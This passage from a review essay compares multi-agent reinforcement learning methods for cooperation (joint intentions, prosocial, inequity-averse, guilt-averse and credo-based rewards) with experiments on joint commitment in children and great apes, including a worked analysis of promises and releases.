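Stacy and colleagues compared Imagined We with two models that each lacked part of its reasoning. In the first, the signaller chose its signals carefully, but the receiver ignored who was better placed to fetch an item. In the second, the agents divided the items according to who could reach them more easily, but picked at random among the signals that were true of the target. On trials with nine items where asking for help was the best option, Imagined We averaged 71.5% of the best possible score, compared with 3.7% for the first model and 19.4% for the second.

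The comparison shows that joint planning and careful wording each add a good deal to the other. But the designers again supplied the possible goals, the rewards and the assumption that both agents are on the same side.

### Intentions that agents learn for themselves

Designers don't have to supply the list of goals. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions*, agents under a common reward learned a set of joint intentions as they trained. At every time step, the method works as follows:

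1. The agent that can see the most others becomes a commander, and all the agents it can see join its team. The process repeats until every agent belongs to a team.
2. The commander picks one of 16 numbers, based on what it observes. The number stands for the team's joint intention.
3. Each member chooses its own action, based on this number and on what it has observed itself.

The numbers have no meaning at first. Training gives them one by increasing the mutual information between the number z and the change in the commander's observation from o to o′:

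I(z; o′ | o) = H(z | o) − H(z | o, o′)

H measures uncertainty. If all 16 numbers are equally likely, the uncertainty about z is 4 bits. If an onlooker could always tell from what happened next which number the commander had picked, no uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be 4 bits. It would be 0 if the members ignored the number, because what happened next would reveal nothing about it. Training therefore pushes the team to do something recognisably different for each number, and the commander learns from the common reward when to pick each one.

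Liu and colleagues tested the method on four StarCraft tasks and two hunting tasks. In one hunt, six agents chased four prey, and an agent that attacked alone incurred a penalty. QMIX and three other methods learned never to attack, the same failure as in the climbing game. Agents with joint intentions learned to attack together, and they outperformed the other four methods on all six tasks. In the hunts, they also coped with teams of four to eight after training in teams of six, while the other methods got worse.

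Liu and colleagues then tested trained agents with the intentions blanked out. Performance fell to zero on three StarCraft tasks and to 56% of its normal level in the hunt. But a network usually does badly without an input it has always had, so two changes during training are better evidence that the numbers had come to work like intentions. Agents kept to the same number for longer, although nothing forced them to. The numbers that the other agents would have picked from their own observations also grew more similar to the commanders' choices.

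Unlike an ordinary MADDPG team, these agents have a representation of what the team is doing that guides each member's part. This answers part of Zhao's criticism, because the agents formed their goals through learning. But the commander decides alone and the rest obey, so the arrangement is closer to an order than to a shared intention. Nobody has to agree, and a member can't hold the commander to its choice. The commander also has to get the number to its team, whereas the people in the hunting game coordinated using only each other's movements.

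### Holding to a goal in company

Shared intentions may not fully explain why people hold to a goal in the hunting game, because people also stick to goals that are theirs alone. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly people do this and whether the presence of others makes a difference. Tao Gao, who supervised Zhao's thesis, worked on both this study and the 2022 hunting experiment.

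Participants had to steer a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant destinations in as few steps as possible, and could earn a small bonus for doing so. Each move carried a 10% chance of a random push to a neighbouring square. In the tenth and last round, the push was planned. It came as soon as a participant first moved towards one destination and away from the other, and it left the figure closer to the other destination than to the first. An agent that only wanted to save steps would then have switched destinations.

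Of 50 people who played alone in a room, 56% carried on to their original destination. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because in the first nine rounds people ended up at the worse destination only 1.8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues then tested three more groups of 50, each in a different kind of company:

| | Kept to the original destination | Extra steps in the last round |
|---|---|---|
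| Alone | 56% | 1.24 |
| With a program on the same map | 88% | 1.88 |
| With another person on the same map | 92% | 2.48 |
| With someone reading a book in the room | 86% | 1.88 |

Participants in the second group believed that the program was a person in another room, so their result doesn't show how people behave beside a program they know is a program. Even a bystander with a book made people more likely to hold to their goal, at the expense of their assigned task.

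A designer could imitate this by adding a penalty for changing destination, as long as the agent's input includes the destination it first chose. To match people's behavior, the penalty would also have to be larger when someone else is present. Cheng and colleagues suggest that commitment may have begun in joint activities, where others need to know what a person will do next, and that people later applied it to their own plans.

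So each person in a hunting team may have stuck with one prey partly out of this habit. But the habit can't explain how the team came to agree on which prey to hunt. Three hunters who began with different prey would each stick with their own, and being with others would make them even less likely to switch.

People's other tendencies in the grid game would have made agreement even harder. Cheng and colleagues told participants who shared a map that it didn't matter whether they chose the same destination, but participants chose a different one from the program in 70.2% of rounds, and pairs of people ended up at different destinations 66% of the time. Participants gave way mainly when the program had shown its choice first. In the 29 rounds where the participant had shown a choice first, the two ended up at different destinations 55% of the time, which is no different from chance. Cheng and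 colleagues compare giving way to leaving a parking space to a driver who is already heading for it.

In the hunting game, people instead joined chases that others had begun. They must have understood that a partner's choice of prey was a reason to pursue it too, and neither stubbornness nor politeness would have given them that understanding.

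## Whether changing what agents care about closes the gap

The hunters in the Imagined We experiments all gained from the same catch. When agents have individual rewards instead, a designer can give them a reason to help by changing what they care about. Each agent then maximises its own reward plus a term for how the others are doing. Researchers have usually borrowed this term from psychology or economics. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2022, and newer work has mostly kept their formulas but changed where the weights and inputs come from.

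### One prosocial hunter

In the stag hunt, if two hunters care equally about each other's rewards and their own, each needs only half as much confidence that the other will hunt stag before stag becomes the better choice. But a designer may control only one of them. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied whether it helps to make that one alone prosocial, by giving weight to its partner's reward. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where such social preferences help explain why people share money with strangers.

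They proved that when either hunter puts more weight on its partner's reward, the two end up hunting stag from a wider range of starting beliefs. As the prosocial hunter moves towards stag, stag becomes a better choice for the selfish partner too. A designer who wants only a high reward for one agent may therefore do best to make that agent care about its partner.

With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3 and 0 and a partner who chooses at random, a hunter that weights both players' rewards equally values stag at 2.75 and hare at 2.25, while a selfish hunter values stag at 2 and hare at 3. When the two play together, the first starts learning to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare, and the outcome depends on which changes faster. In simulations with similar payoffs, one prosocial hunter was almost as effective as two, though it didn't guarantee success.

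Larger groups were harder to shift toward cooperation. When one agent played the stag hunt with each of four others, making this central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that all five hunted stag, but one prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. Concern for others achieved even less in a weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive A × (lowest effort) − (own effort). If everyone chooses 2, a player who moves up to 3 loses 1 and nobody gains, because the lowest effort is still 2. No amount of concern for the others makes this move worthwhile, so the players need a way to raise their efforts together.

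### Having less and having more

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a preference for fairness. They used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. An agent loses utility at a rate α when others have more than it does, and at a separate rate β when it has more than others:

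Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward and N is the number of agents. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If three agents receive 8, 5 and 2, these values give:

| Reward | Penalty for having less | Penalty for having more | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.225 | 7.775 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.075 | −2.575 |
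| 2 | 22.5 | 0 | −20.5 |

If all three had received 5, each would have a utility of 5. The unequal division therefore lowers the middle agent's utility by 7.575, although its own reward is the same. It also gives this agent a reason to punish the richest one. In the games that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent can fire a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from its target. If the middle agent hits the richest one, the rewards become −42, 4 and 2, and the middle agent's utility rises to 2.8.

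Agents collect rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. They tested groups of five agents in two games, and ordinary learners did badly in both. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped.

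In Cleanup, agents averse to having more than others solved the dilemma, with two of the five regularly cleaning the river. Aversion to having less than others didn't help. In Harvest, a single agent averse to having less could stop the other four from overharvesting by fining them, though the fines used up much of what the group gained.

These benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. They conclude that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning, because an agent that takes too much is penalized long before the apples run out. Some of the improvement therefore comes from making long-term consequences easier to learn.

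### Mixed populations

Social psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how a person weighs their own outcomes against other people's. They express it as an angle, where 0° means caring only about oneself, 45° means caring about oneself and others equally, and 90° means caring only about others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents such orientations in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They drew on Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory, in which people respond to payoffs as they value them, not as the rules of the game state them.

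An agent compares its target angle θ* with the angle θ of the actual rewards:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w · |θ* − θ|

If an agent receives 3 and the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. An agent with a target of 45° then incurs a penalty for being about 27° off.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents that played five at a time. In some populations all agents had the same orientation, and in others the orientations varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest, along with an equality score, which is 1 when all agents receive the same reward.

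| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists produced a lot of reward, but a few agents received most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the reward, which wasn't possible for all of them, so most did the work while a few specialised in eating. The mixed populations with an average of 75° shared the reward much more evenly.

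McKee and colleagues credit this to diversity, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the higher average orientation may explain much of the improvement. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and mixed populations, mixing made little difference in either game. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of orientations helped slightly in Harvest when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) later examined how mixed preferences affect the variety of policies agents learn.

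### What the partner expected

An agent can also care about whether it has disappointed someone. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used a 2007 model by the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg, in which people feel guilty when someone gets less than they expected. The agent subtracts this amount from its own reward:

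s · max(0, φ − r)

Here r is the partner's reward, φ is the reward the agent thinks the partner expected, and s is the agent's sensitivity to guilt. To work out φ, the agent needs beliefs about what its partner will do and about what the partner thinks the agent will do. The formula is therefore a simple model of the feeling that makes Victor hold the lift door when Carla expects him to.

In Nguyen and colleagues' stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. A hunter who hunts hare alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose a hunter thinks its partner expected 4, but the partner is in fact hunting hare. If the hunter also hunts hare, the partner gets 2, so the choice is worth 2 − 2s to the hunter, where s is the weight it gives to its partner's shortfall. If it hunts stag, the partner gets 3, and the choice is worth 0 − s. Stag is therefore better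 when s exceeds 2, and both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium as long as both hunters' expectations stay this high.

Selfish learners failed to cooperate in a grid version of this game. Agents with guilt aversion learned to hunt stag together, and when they started close to the hares, they learned faster than inequity-averse agents. But Nguyen and colleagues gave the guilt-averse agents a lot of help. Each agent knew its partner's payoffs and, after every game, found out whether its partner's policy had been cooperative.

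### Self, team and everyone

People at work often belong to a small team inside a larger organisation, and have to balance its goals against their own and everyone else's. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, first released in 2022, drew on research in organisational psychology about such systems of teams. An agent's "credo" divides its concern three ways:

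R = ψ · (own reward) + τ · (team's average) + ω · (everyone's average)

The three weights add up to 1. In Cleanup, with six agents in three teams of two, agents that cared only about everyone's average (ω = 1) earned 230.3 on average. With ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, they earned 305.5, or 33% more. In a typical run, the first group had four cleaners and two pickers, while the second had two cleaners and four pickers.

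The formula suggests why. When ω = 1, an apple is worth 1/6 to every agent, whoever eats it. With a little self-interest (ω = 0.8), an agent's own apple is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 to it, and another agent's apple is worth 0.13. This difference makes it easier for an agent to learn that it should be picking. Agents that cared only about the average had just as much reason to adopt the better division of labour, but they didn't find it. Radke and colleagues suspect that the credit assignment problem also contributes, since it gets harder as more agents share a reward.

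In a second experiment, 25 agents in five teams played prisoner's dilemmas against teammates and outsiders. When helping meant giving up little reward, agents trained to maximize only their own team's average reward learned to cooperate with nearly everyone. Cooperating with an outsider only lowered the team's reward in that round, so these agents weren't simply following their objective. An agent's cooperative behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to its objective while it is still learning.

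### Caring without seeing others' rewards

Later researchers let agents learn the weights. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each agent learns what share of its reward to give to each of the others. In a group of three, an agent might end up maximising 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each partner's. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes another method that adjusts how agents share rewards, aiming to narrow the gap between what a group earns in equilibrium and what it could earn with perfect coordination.

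Most of these methods require agents to know one another's rewards, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but rarely possible elsewhere. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, does without this information. Each agent i learns a model fᵢ that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the model to another agent j:

r̂ⱼ = fᵢ(oⱼ, aⱼ, o′ⱼ)

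The result r̂ⱼ is what agent i would have earned in j's place. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can infer that a partner eating an apple is earning a reward. These estimates replace the true rewards in the older formulas. During training, agents still need access to the others' observations and actions.

Some versions add a look-ahead, which uses the agent's own value estimates to judge what the other agent's position is likely to bring. An agent that has just cleaned the river then no longer seems badly off, because apples will soon grow for it. With five agents in Cleanup, the results included:

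| | Total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Concern for others' average, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The experiment shows that agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. It doesn't show that estimated rewards are better than true ones, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead. Without it, their total reward was about half as large, which was less than that of agents with true rewards. Inequity-averse agents that used the look-ahead also earned nothing in Cleanup when they could see only part of the map and had no memory.

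In a game called Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Some self-referenced agents reached it, but the same three pulled the lever every time. The researchers then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated past returns, which makes further gains worth less to an agent that is already ahead. With the ledger, inequity-averse agents shared the lever-pulling, and even the worst-off gained on average, but the total fell to about 13.

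The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever on the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled only 18% of the time (10 × 0.35³ × 0.65²). The agents had a reason to take turns but no way to settle whose turn it was. Giving them more accurate ledgers hardly changed the result.

### Choosing the weights

Researchers have to choose how much the agents care about each other's rewards. Hughes and colleagues searched over values of α and β, and McKee and colleagues chose the value of w that earned populations of altruists the most. For five agents in Cleanup, the self-referenced study compared 108 settings. A poor choice can lead to large losses. In that study's version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended with a total of −1,935, which they could only have reached by fining one another.

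The designer also has to decide what counts as a good result. In Cleanup, the setting with the highest total reward left the poorest agent with almost nothing, while the self-referenced agents with inequity aversion did best on a measure that also rewards balance. A fair outcome does not necessarily mean that agents care about one another. In Harvest, the poorest agent did best in a control where agents ignored one another and only the scale of their own rewards changed.

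Zhao's complaint that designers settle cooperation in advance therefore applies to these methods too. Learning the weights doesn't fully answer it, since a designer still chooses the goal used to learn them. Even if people don't choose how much they care about others either, those who care about each other still have to decide whether to do a particular thing together. These agents have no separate step for that decision.

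### Partners who don't care

An agent that cares about its partner can be easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that weights both payoffs equally cooperates even with a partner who always defects, so it gets 0 every time while the partner gets 5. Further learning won't protect the agent, because cooperating already maximises the combined payoff.

Inequity aversion offers more protection in this game. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 5β, so the agent cooperates if β is above 0.4. An agent with β above 0.4 therefore cooperates only with cooperators, but two such agents need to trust each other to cooperate, as in the stag hunt.

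The protection didn't carry over to Cleanup. There, Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to having more than others were "quite exploitable", and that cooperation required the whole group to share the aversion. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent may lose out in a social dilemma, and recommend strategies that cooperate only if the partner does.

### A promise and a release

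Gilbert could accept all these results and still object that caring about someone is different from owing them something. Researchers could test the difference by having a partner release the agent from a promise while every payoff stays the same.

Suppose Paul has promised to help Vera carry a table. If he stays, he gets a payoff of 1 and she gets 4. If he leaves, he gets 3 and she gets 1. Partway through, Vera tells him he is free to go, although she would still be better off if he stayed.

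An agent in Paul's place might put weight w on Vera's payoff and 1 − w on its own. Staying is then worth 1 + 3w and leaving is worth 3 − 2w, so the agent stays if w is above 0.4. Vera's words change neither value. An agent with w = 0.5 stays even if she has released it from the promise, and an agent with w = 0.3 leaves even if she hasn't, which breaks the promise. No weight makes an agent stay until Vera releases it and then leave.

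Agents with inequity aversion, social value orientation, credo or self-referenced preferences rank actions by the rewards that people receive, or by estimates of those rewards. A release changes neither, so it doesn't change the ranking. Even the ledger in Escape Room records only past returns. A kind person might stay after a release, and there is nothing wrong with that. But people who would prefer to leave can still keep a promise until the other person releases them, and a preference over outcomes alone can't produce this pattern.

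Guilt aversion can close the gap because it depends on what Vera expects. Suppose the agent otherwise cares only about its own payoff, which is 1 if it stays and 3 if it leaves, and its sensitivity to guilt is s = 1. Vera gets 1 if the agent leaves. If she expects 4, leaving is worth 3 − (4 − 1) = 0 to the agent, so it stays. If she releases the agent and now expects only 1, leaving is worth 3, so it leaves. Nguyen and colleagues' agents form their beliefs from past play, so a designer would have to make them respond to a spoken release as well.

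But expecting something is different from being entitled to it. Suppose Paul has let Vera down so often that she no longer expects him to stay, but she has never released him. If Paul were a guilt-averse agent, he would lose nothing by leaving, while Gilbert would say he is still bound.

A defender of reward maximisation can reply that the promise should be part of the state. Let m be 1 while the promise is in force and 0 once Vera has cancelled it, and subtract k · m from the reward for leaving. With k = 3, leaving is worth 0 before the release and 3 afterwards, and staying is worth 1 throughout. The four agents then behave as follows:

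| Agent | Promise in force | Vera releases it | Vera loses hope but doesn't release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for Vera, w = 0.5 | stays | stays | stays |
| Concern for Vera, w = 0.3 | leaves | leaves | leaves |
| Guilt aversion, s = 1 | stays | leaves | leaves |
| Recorded promise, k = 3 | stays | leaves | stays |

This reply succeeds as far as behaviour goes. The last agent doesn't care about Vera, so its behaviour comes from the record and the penalty, not from a social preference. Someone must also write rules for what counts as a promise, who may cancel it and whether a forced promise counts. Gilbert would still deny that the penalty creates an obligation. However, the rules give Vera a power that the neighbour in the hall lacks, because only her word sets m to 0. The designer created that power, but people also learn how promises work from a practice they didn't invent.

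None of these experiments included promises, although Escape Room would be a good place to test them. If three agents could promise to pull the lever in the next round, and the other two could rely on those promises, exactly three would pull. The group could use the ledger to decide whose turn it was to promise, which would share the burden and still earn the full 17.

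## What children and apes do when a partner stops cooperating

Psychologists have come closer than MARL researchers to testing promises. They have a partner start an activity with a young child or an ape and stop partway through, then record how the child or ape reacts. Tomasello's claim that only humans form joint goals and commitments rests largely on such experiments. It is useful to compare each result with what a pure reward maximiser would have done, that is, an agent that understands the task and cares only about its own toy, food or fun.

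### The partner who let go

*Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) reported the most influential of these experiments. The researchers tested 16 children aged 18 months and 16 aged 24 months on four tasks with an adult. In two tasks, the pair had to get a toy out of an apparatus, such as a long tube that opened only if both pulled. The other two were games without a prize, such as bouncing a block on a small trampoline that collapsed unless both held it. At a set point, the adult stopped and looked at the child for 15 seconds without responding.

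All 32 children tried at least once to get their partner to cooperate again. They pointed at the apparatus, pushed his handle towards him or said things like "Lift it". On average, they communicated with him during 60% of interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months.

Three chimpanzees raised by humans, two aged 51 months and one aged 33 months, did similar tasks with a familiar caretaker. They worked for food but had no interest in the trampoline. In 22 interruptions, they tried to carry on alone 11 times, gave up on the task 8 times and waited 3 times. They never communicated, although in another study the same three had handed objects to a human when they needed help.

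A maximiser that wanted the toy would also have tried to bring the adult back at first, if it thought this might work. With practice it would have stopped trying and waited, because the adult resumed after 15 seconds whatever the child did. In the tasks with a prize, carrying on alone was the worst choice because the apparatus took two to operate. The toddlers therefore behaved more like competent maximisers than the chimpanzees did. Warneken and colleagues accept they can't fully rule out that the children saw the adult as a "social tool" that had stopped working.

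Of the 32 children, 30 tried to put a toy back into the apparatus, apparently to play again. A maximiser would do the same if it valued the game rather than the toy. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes a later experiment in which children tried to bring a partner back even when they could have played in much the same way alone. That is harder to explain if the children saw the partner only as a tool. Nobody had tried this version with apes.

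### Whether an agreement makes a difference

*Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, 2009) added a comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. An adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined the child's own game uninvited, and then stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to bring her back, or waited for her, more often if there had been an agreement, but the 24 two-year-olds showed no such difference. Children try to bring partners back at 18 months, well before they seem to care about agreements, so these attempts alone are poor evidence of commitment.

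A maximiser loses the same game whether or not its partner agreed to play, but it may react differently because an agreement is evidence about the partner. Suppose a resumed game is worth 1 and the effort of asking subtracts 0.2. If asking raises the chance of a return by 0.1 for an uninvited partner and by 0.5 for one who agreed to play, a maximiser will ask only the partner who agreed.

In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), children either agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet or did their own puzzle while the puppet did another. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it and take over its role. The same difficulty arises here, because a child who only wanted the shared puzzle finished would also have had reason to do all of this.

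The best evidence concerns excuses. Tomasello reports that children protest when a partner breaks a joint commitment, but forgive one who makes an excuse before leaving. Children who have to leave often excuse themselves or ask permission. An excuse doesn't bring the partner back, so an agent that ranks outcomes only by the rewards people receive would react the same way whether or not the partner gave one. If an excuse is enough, children's rule is closer to Cohen and Levesque's, which requires a departing team member to tell the others, than to Gilbert's, which requires their consent.

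### When one partner gets paid first

Another test gives one partner its reward early. By Tomasello's account, when two chimpanzees worked together and one unexpectedly got its food midway, that one nearly always took the food and left. In a matching 2012 study by Hamann and others, three-year-olds who got their reward early put off enjoying it and kept working until the other child had one too.

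A selfish maximiser would have left, because further work takes effort and brings it nothing. Suppose instead that an agent puts weight w on its partner's payoff and 1 − w on its own. If the partner's reward is worth 4 and the remaining effort lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, it stays when 4w > 1 − w, or w > 0.2. The children's persistence is therefore good evidence against pure selfishness, but concern for the partner could produce it without any commitment.

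Chimpanzees also resemble selfish maximisers when they can choose between pulling in food alone and pulling in the same amount with a partner. They choose each option equally often, while children prefer to work together.

### The stag hunt with real players

In a stag hunt, a maximiser that doubts that its partner will cooperate has a reason to communicate. In *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011) let pairs of chimpanzees start on a poor food, the "hare", then offered a better one, the "stag", that took two to retrieve. A chimpanzee that went for the stag alone lost both foods. Pairs nearly always succeeded, usually because one set off and the other followed.

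In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game*, Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2014) gave the same game to 20 pairs of four-year-olds, with rice puffs as hare and gummy bears as stag. The children did equally well with or without a curtain between them. The researchers then made the game riskier for ten chimpanzees and 24 new pairs of children, mostly four-year-olds, by using a better reward as hare and removing or masking the sounds that had signalled the stag and a partner's departure. In half the trials, a longer barrier hid the partners from each other until both had reached the stag.

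| | Chimpanzees: low risk | Chimpanzees: high risk | Children: low risk | Children: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both went for the stag | 91% | 53% | 96% | 85% |
| Communication before either left the hare | none | none | 4% | 48% |

The drop in the children's success was not statistically significant. When the children spoke before leaving the hare, they mostly gave information, such as "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears came in red balls). Tomasello later attributed the drop in the chimpanzees' success to the barrier, but the 91% and 53% figures come from games that also differed in the value of the hare and in the sounds. In the riskier game, the barrier reduced cooperation only among chimpanzees that had first played without it.

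In that game, each chimpanzee left its hare in 69% of trials, and both left in 53%. When one left, its partner joined it about 77% of the time (53/69), so leaving was the better choice as long as the hare was worth less than about three quarters of the stag. The chimpanzees had little success in coordinating their decisions, since both would have left only slightly less often, in 48% of trials, if each had left independently 69% of the time.

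Duguid and colleagues think the children spoke to establish that both knew the stag was there. A selfish maximiser able to speak would have done the same, because telling a partner about the stag makes the partner more likely to come. The experiment is good evidence that children communicate when cooperating is risky, but it doesn't show that they feel bound to each other. Chimpanzees sometimes called or gestured once they were waiting at the stag, and did so more the longer they waited.

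In another experiment that Tomasello describes, pairs had to choose the same box out of several. Chimpanzees eventually settled on one box, but took just as long with a new partner. Children coordinated faster with each new partner. The chimpanzees seem to have learned which box to choose, as an independent learner would, whereas the children learned that they had to match their partner's choice.

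### Apes that go back to a partner

Evidence against a sharp divide comes mainly from three studies led by Raphaela Heesen. For *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2021), observers watched 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in four zoos for about 1,300 hours. When something outside the pair interrupted grooming or play, the same two apes resumed 71% of the time on average. In about 73% of those cases, they went back to the same part of the body or the same type of play.

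A maximiser that enjoyed being groomed would also resume, especially since most partners had stayed where they were. When food interrupted them, the apes resumed only 28% of the time. This suggests a preference that a more attractive option can outweigh, although people also leave shared activities, such as conversations, to eat.

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes*, examined how apes begin and end joint activities. They distinguish the feeling of obligation from the signals partners exchange to start and finish an activity together. Bonobos used looks or signals before 90% of their joint activities and when ending 92%. Chimpanzees did so before 69% and when ending 86%. Bonobos spent less time starting and ending activities with close companions, much as people are less formal with friends, but friendship made no such difference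 in chimpanzees.

Any animal that needs a partner has a reason to signal before a joint activity starts. Signals on leaving are harder to explain by immediate reward, though they might help to keep a partner for next time. The figures for signals at the end are also based on a loose criterion, since they include cases where only one partner glanced at the other.

The closest counterpart to the experiment with toddlers is Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*. A human and an ape pulled a garden hose back and forth, which worked only if the stronger adult apes held back. The human then dropped the hose and stood still, for 30 seconds with bonobos and an average of 22 with chimpanzees, though for chimpanzees the researchers analysed only the first 15 seconds. The table sets the results beside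 those from 2006:

| | Age | Tried to bring the partner back at least once | Did so in the first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 2006 | 18 or 24 months | 32 of 32 | not reported |
| Young chimpanzees, 2006 | 33 to 51 months | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Infant bonobos, 2025 | 2.5 to 4.5 years | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Adult bonobos, 2025 | 6 to 30 years | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Adult chimpanzees, 2025 | 9 to 23 years | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

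Adult apes often handed the hose back or jerked it through the mesh as if to restart the game. Infant bonobos mostly touched the human, perhaps because they feared being abandoned. The two experiments counted attempts somewhat differently, but they suggest that the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment may have been too young to try to bring a partner back. There were also very few of them. Even if half of all young chimpanzees would try, one in eight samples of three would include none that did.

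### Obligation or a wish to continue

Tomasello argued that the earlier ape studies show "a preference not a commitment", since an ape may return to a partner simply because it likes grooming. He looks for signs of commitment such as persisting until both partners reach the goal, protesting, apologizing, asking permission and showing guilt. One bonobo experiment found that the apes were more likely to resume grooming each other than to resume solitary activities, but he objects that a liking for company would explain this. The experiments with children instead compare two social activities, only one of which began with an agreement.

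Heesen and colleagues (2025) largely accept this point. They call attempts to bring a partner back necessary for joint commitment but not sufficient, since apes may just enjoy tug-of-war and understand that the game needs two players. They recommend comparing apes that play with a human to apes that play alongside one. They also want to know how often apes signal to a motionless human when there has been no game, because some of the apparent attempts to bring a partner back may have been general bids for attention.

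The same caution applies to the 2006 toddler study, which also lacked this comparison. Tomasello's stricter signs are fairer to three-year-olds than to apes because, as he acknowledges, apologizing and asking permission are difficult without language. Michael and colleagues' theory of the sense of commitment allows for an intermediate case, in which an ape is motivated by a partner's reliance on it but doesn't understand that it owes the partner anything. None of these ape experiments tested for this.

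### Different tasks and different cultures

The comparison between species is uneven in other ways. Children played with an adult of their own species, while the apes' partners in the interruption experiments were human, and adult apes played through a mesh. The chimpanzees in the 2006 study watched the demonstrations from another cage and, unlike the children, could not explore the apparatus first. A human partner may also make the task easier. Tomasello describes bonobos that tried to re-engage humans who stopped playing but did not try to re-engage other bonobos.

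Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, argue that research on Western children has made some culturally specific behaviours look universal among humans. They cite a study of joint attention, in which an infant and a partner attend to something together, across three human and three chimpanzee settings. It found no feature unique to humans, and the range of behaviour in the two species overlapped. Some researchers treat smiling and looking back and forth between an object and a partner as marks of joint attention, but these behaviours are not common everywhere, and not every culture prefers to indicate things by pointing with the hand.

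The review deliberately collects findings that conflict with Tomasello's theory, and it doesn't claim that apes cooperate as well as people. Some of the findings are disputed. For example, the review says that apes can follow pointing in certain conditions, but Tomasello objects that they mostly succeed when the finger is within about 10 centimetres of the target.

According to Heesen and colleagues, all the research on how commitment develops in children comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Children elsewhere may begin to protest at a different age, or may show in another way that a partner has let them down.

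### Tests for artificial agents

A model of human cooperation should reproduce the behaviour seen in these experiments. Designers could test this by letting two trained agents exchange signals, having one stop cooperating, and varying whether they had agreed to work together and whether the one that stops gives notice. They could also reward one agent early or, in a stag hunt, make the hare more valuable and hide the partner.

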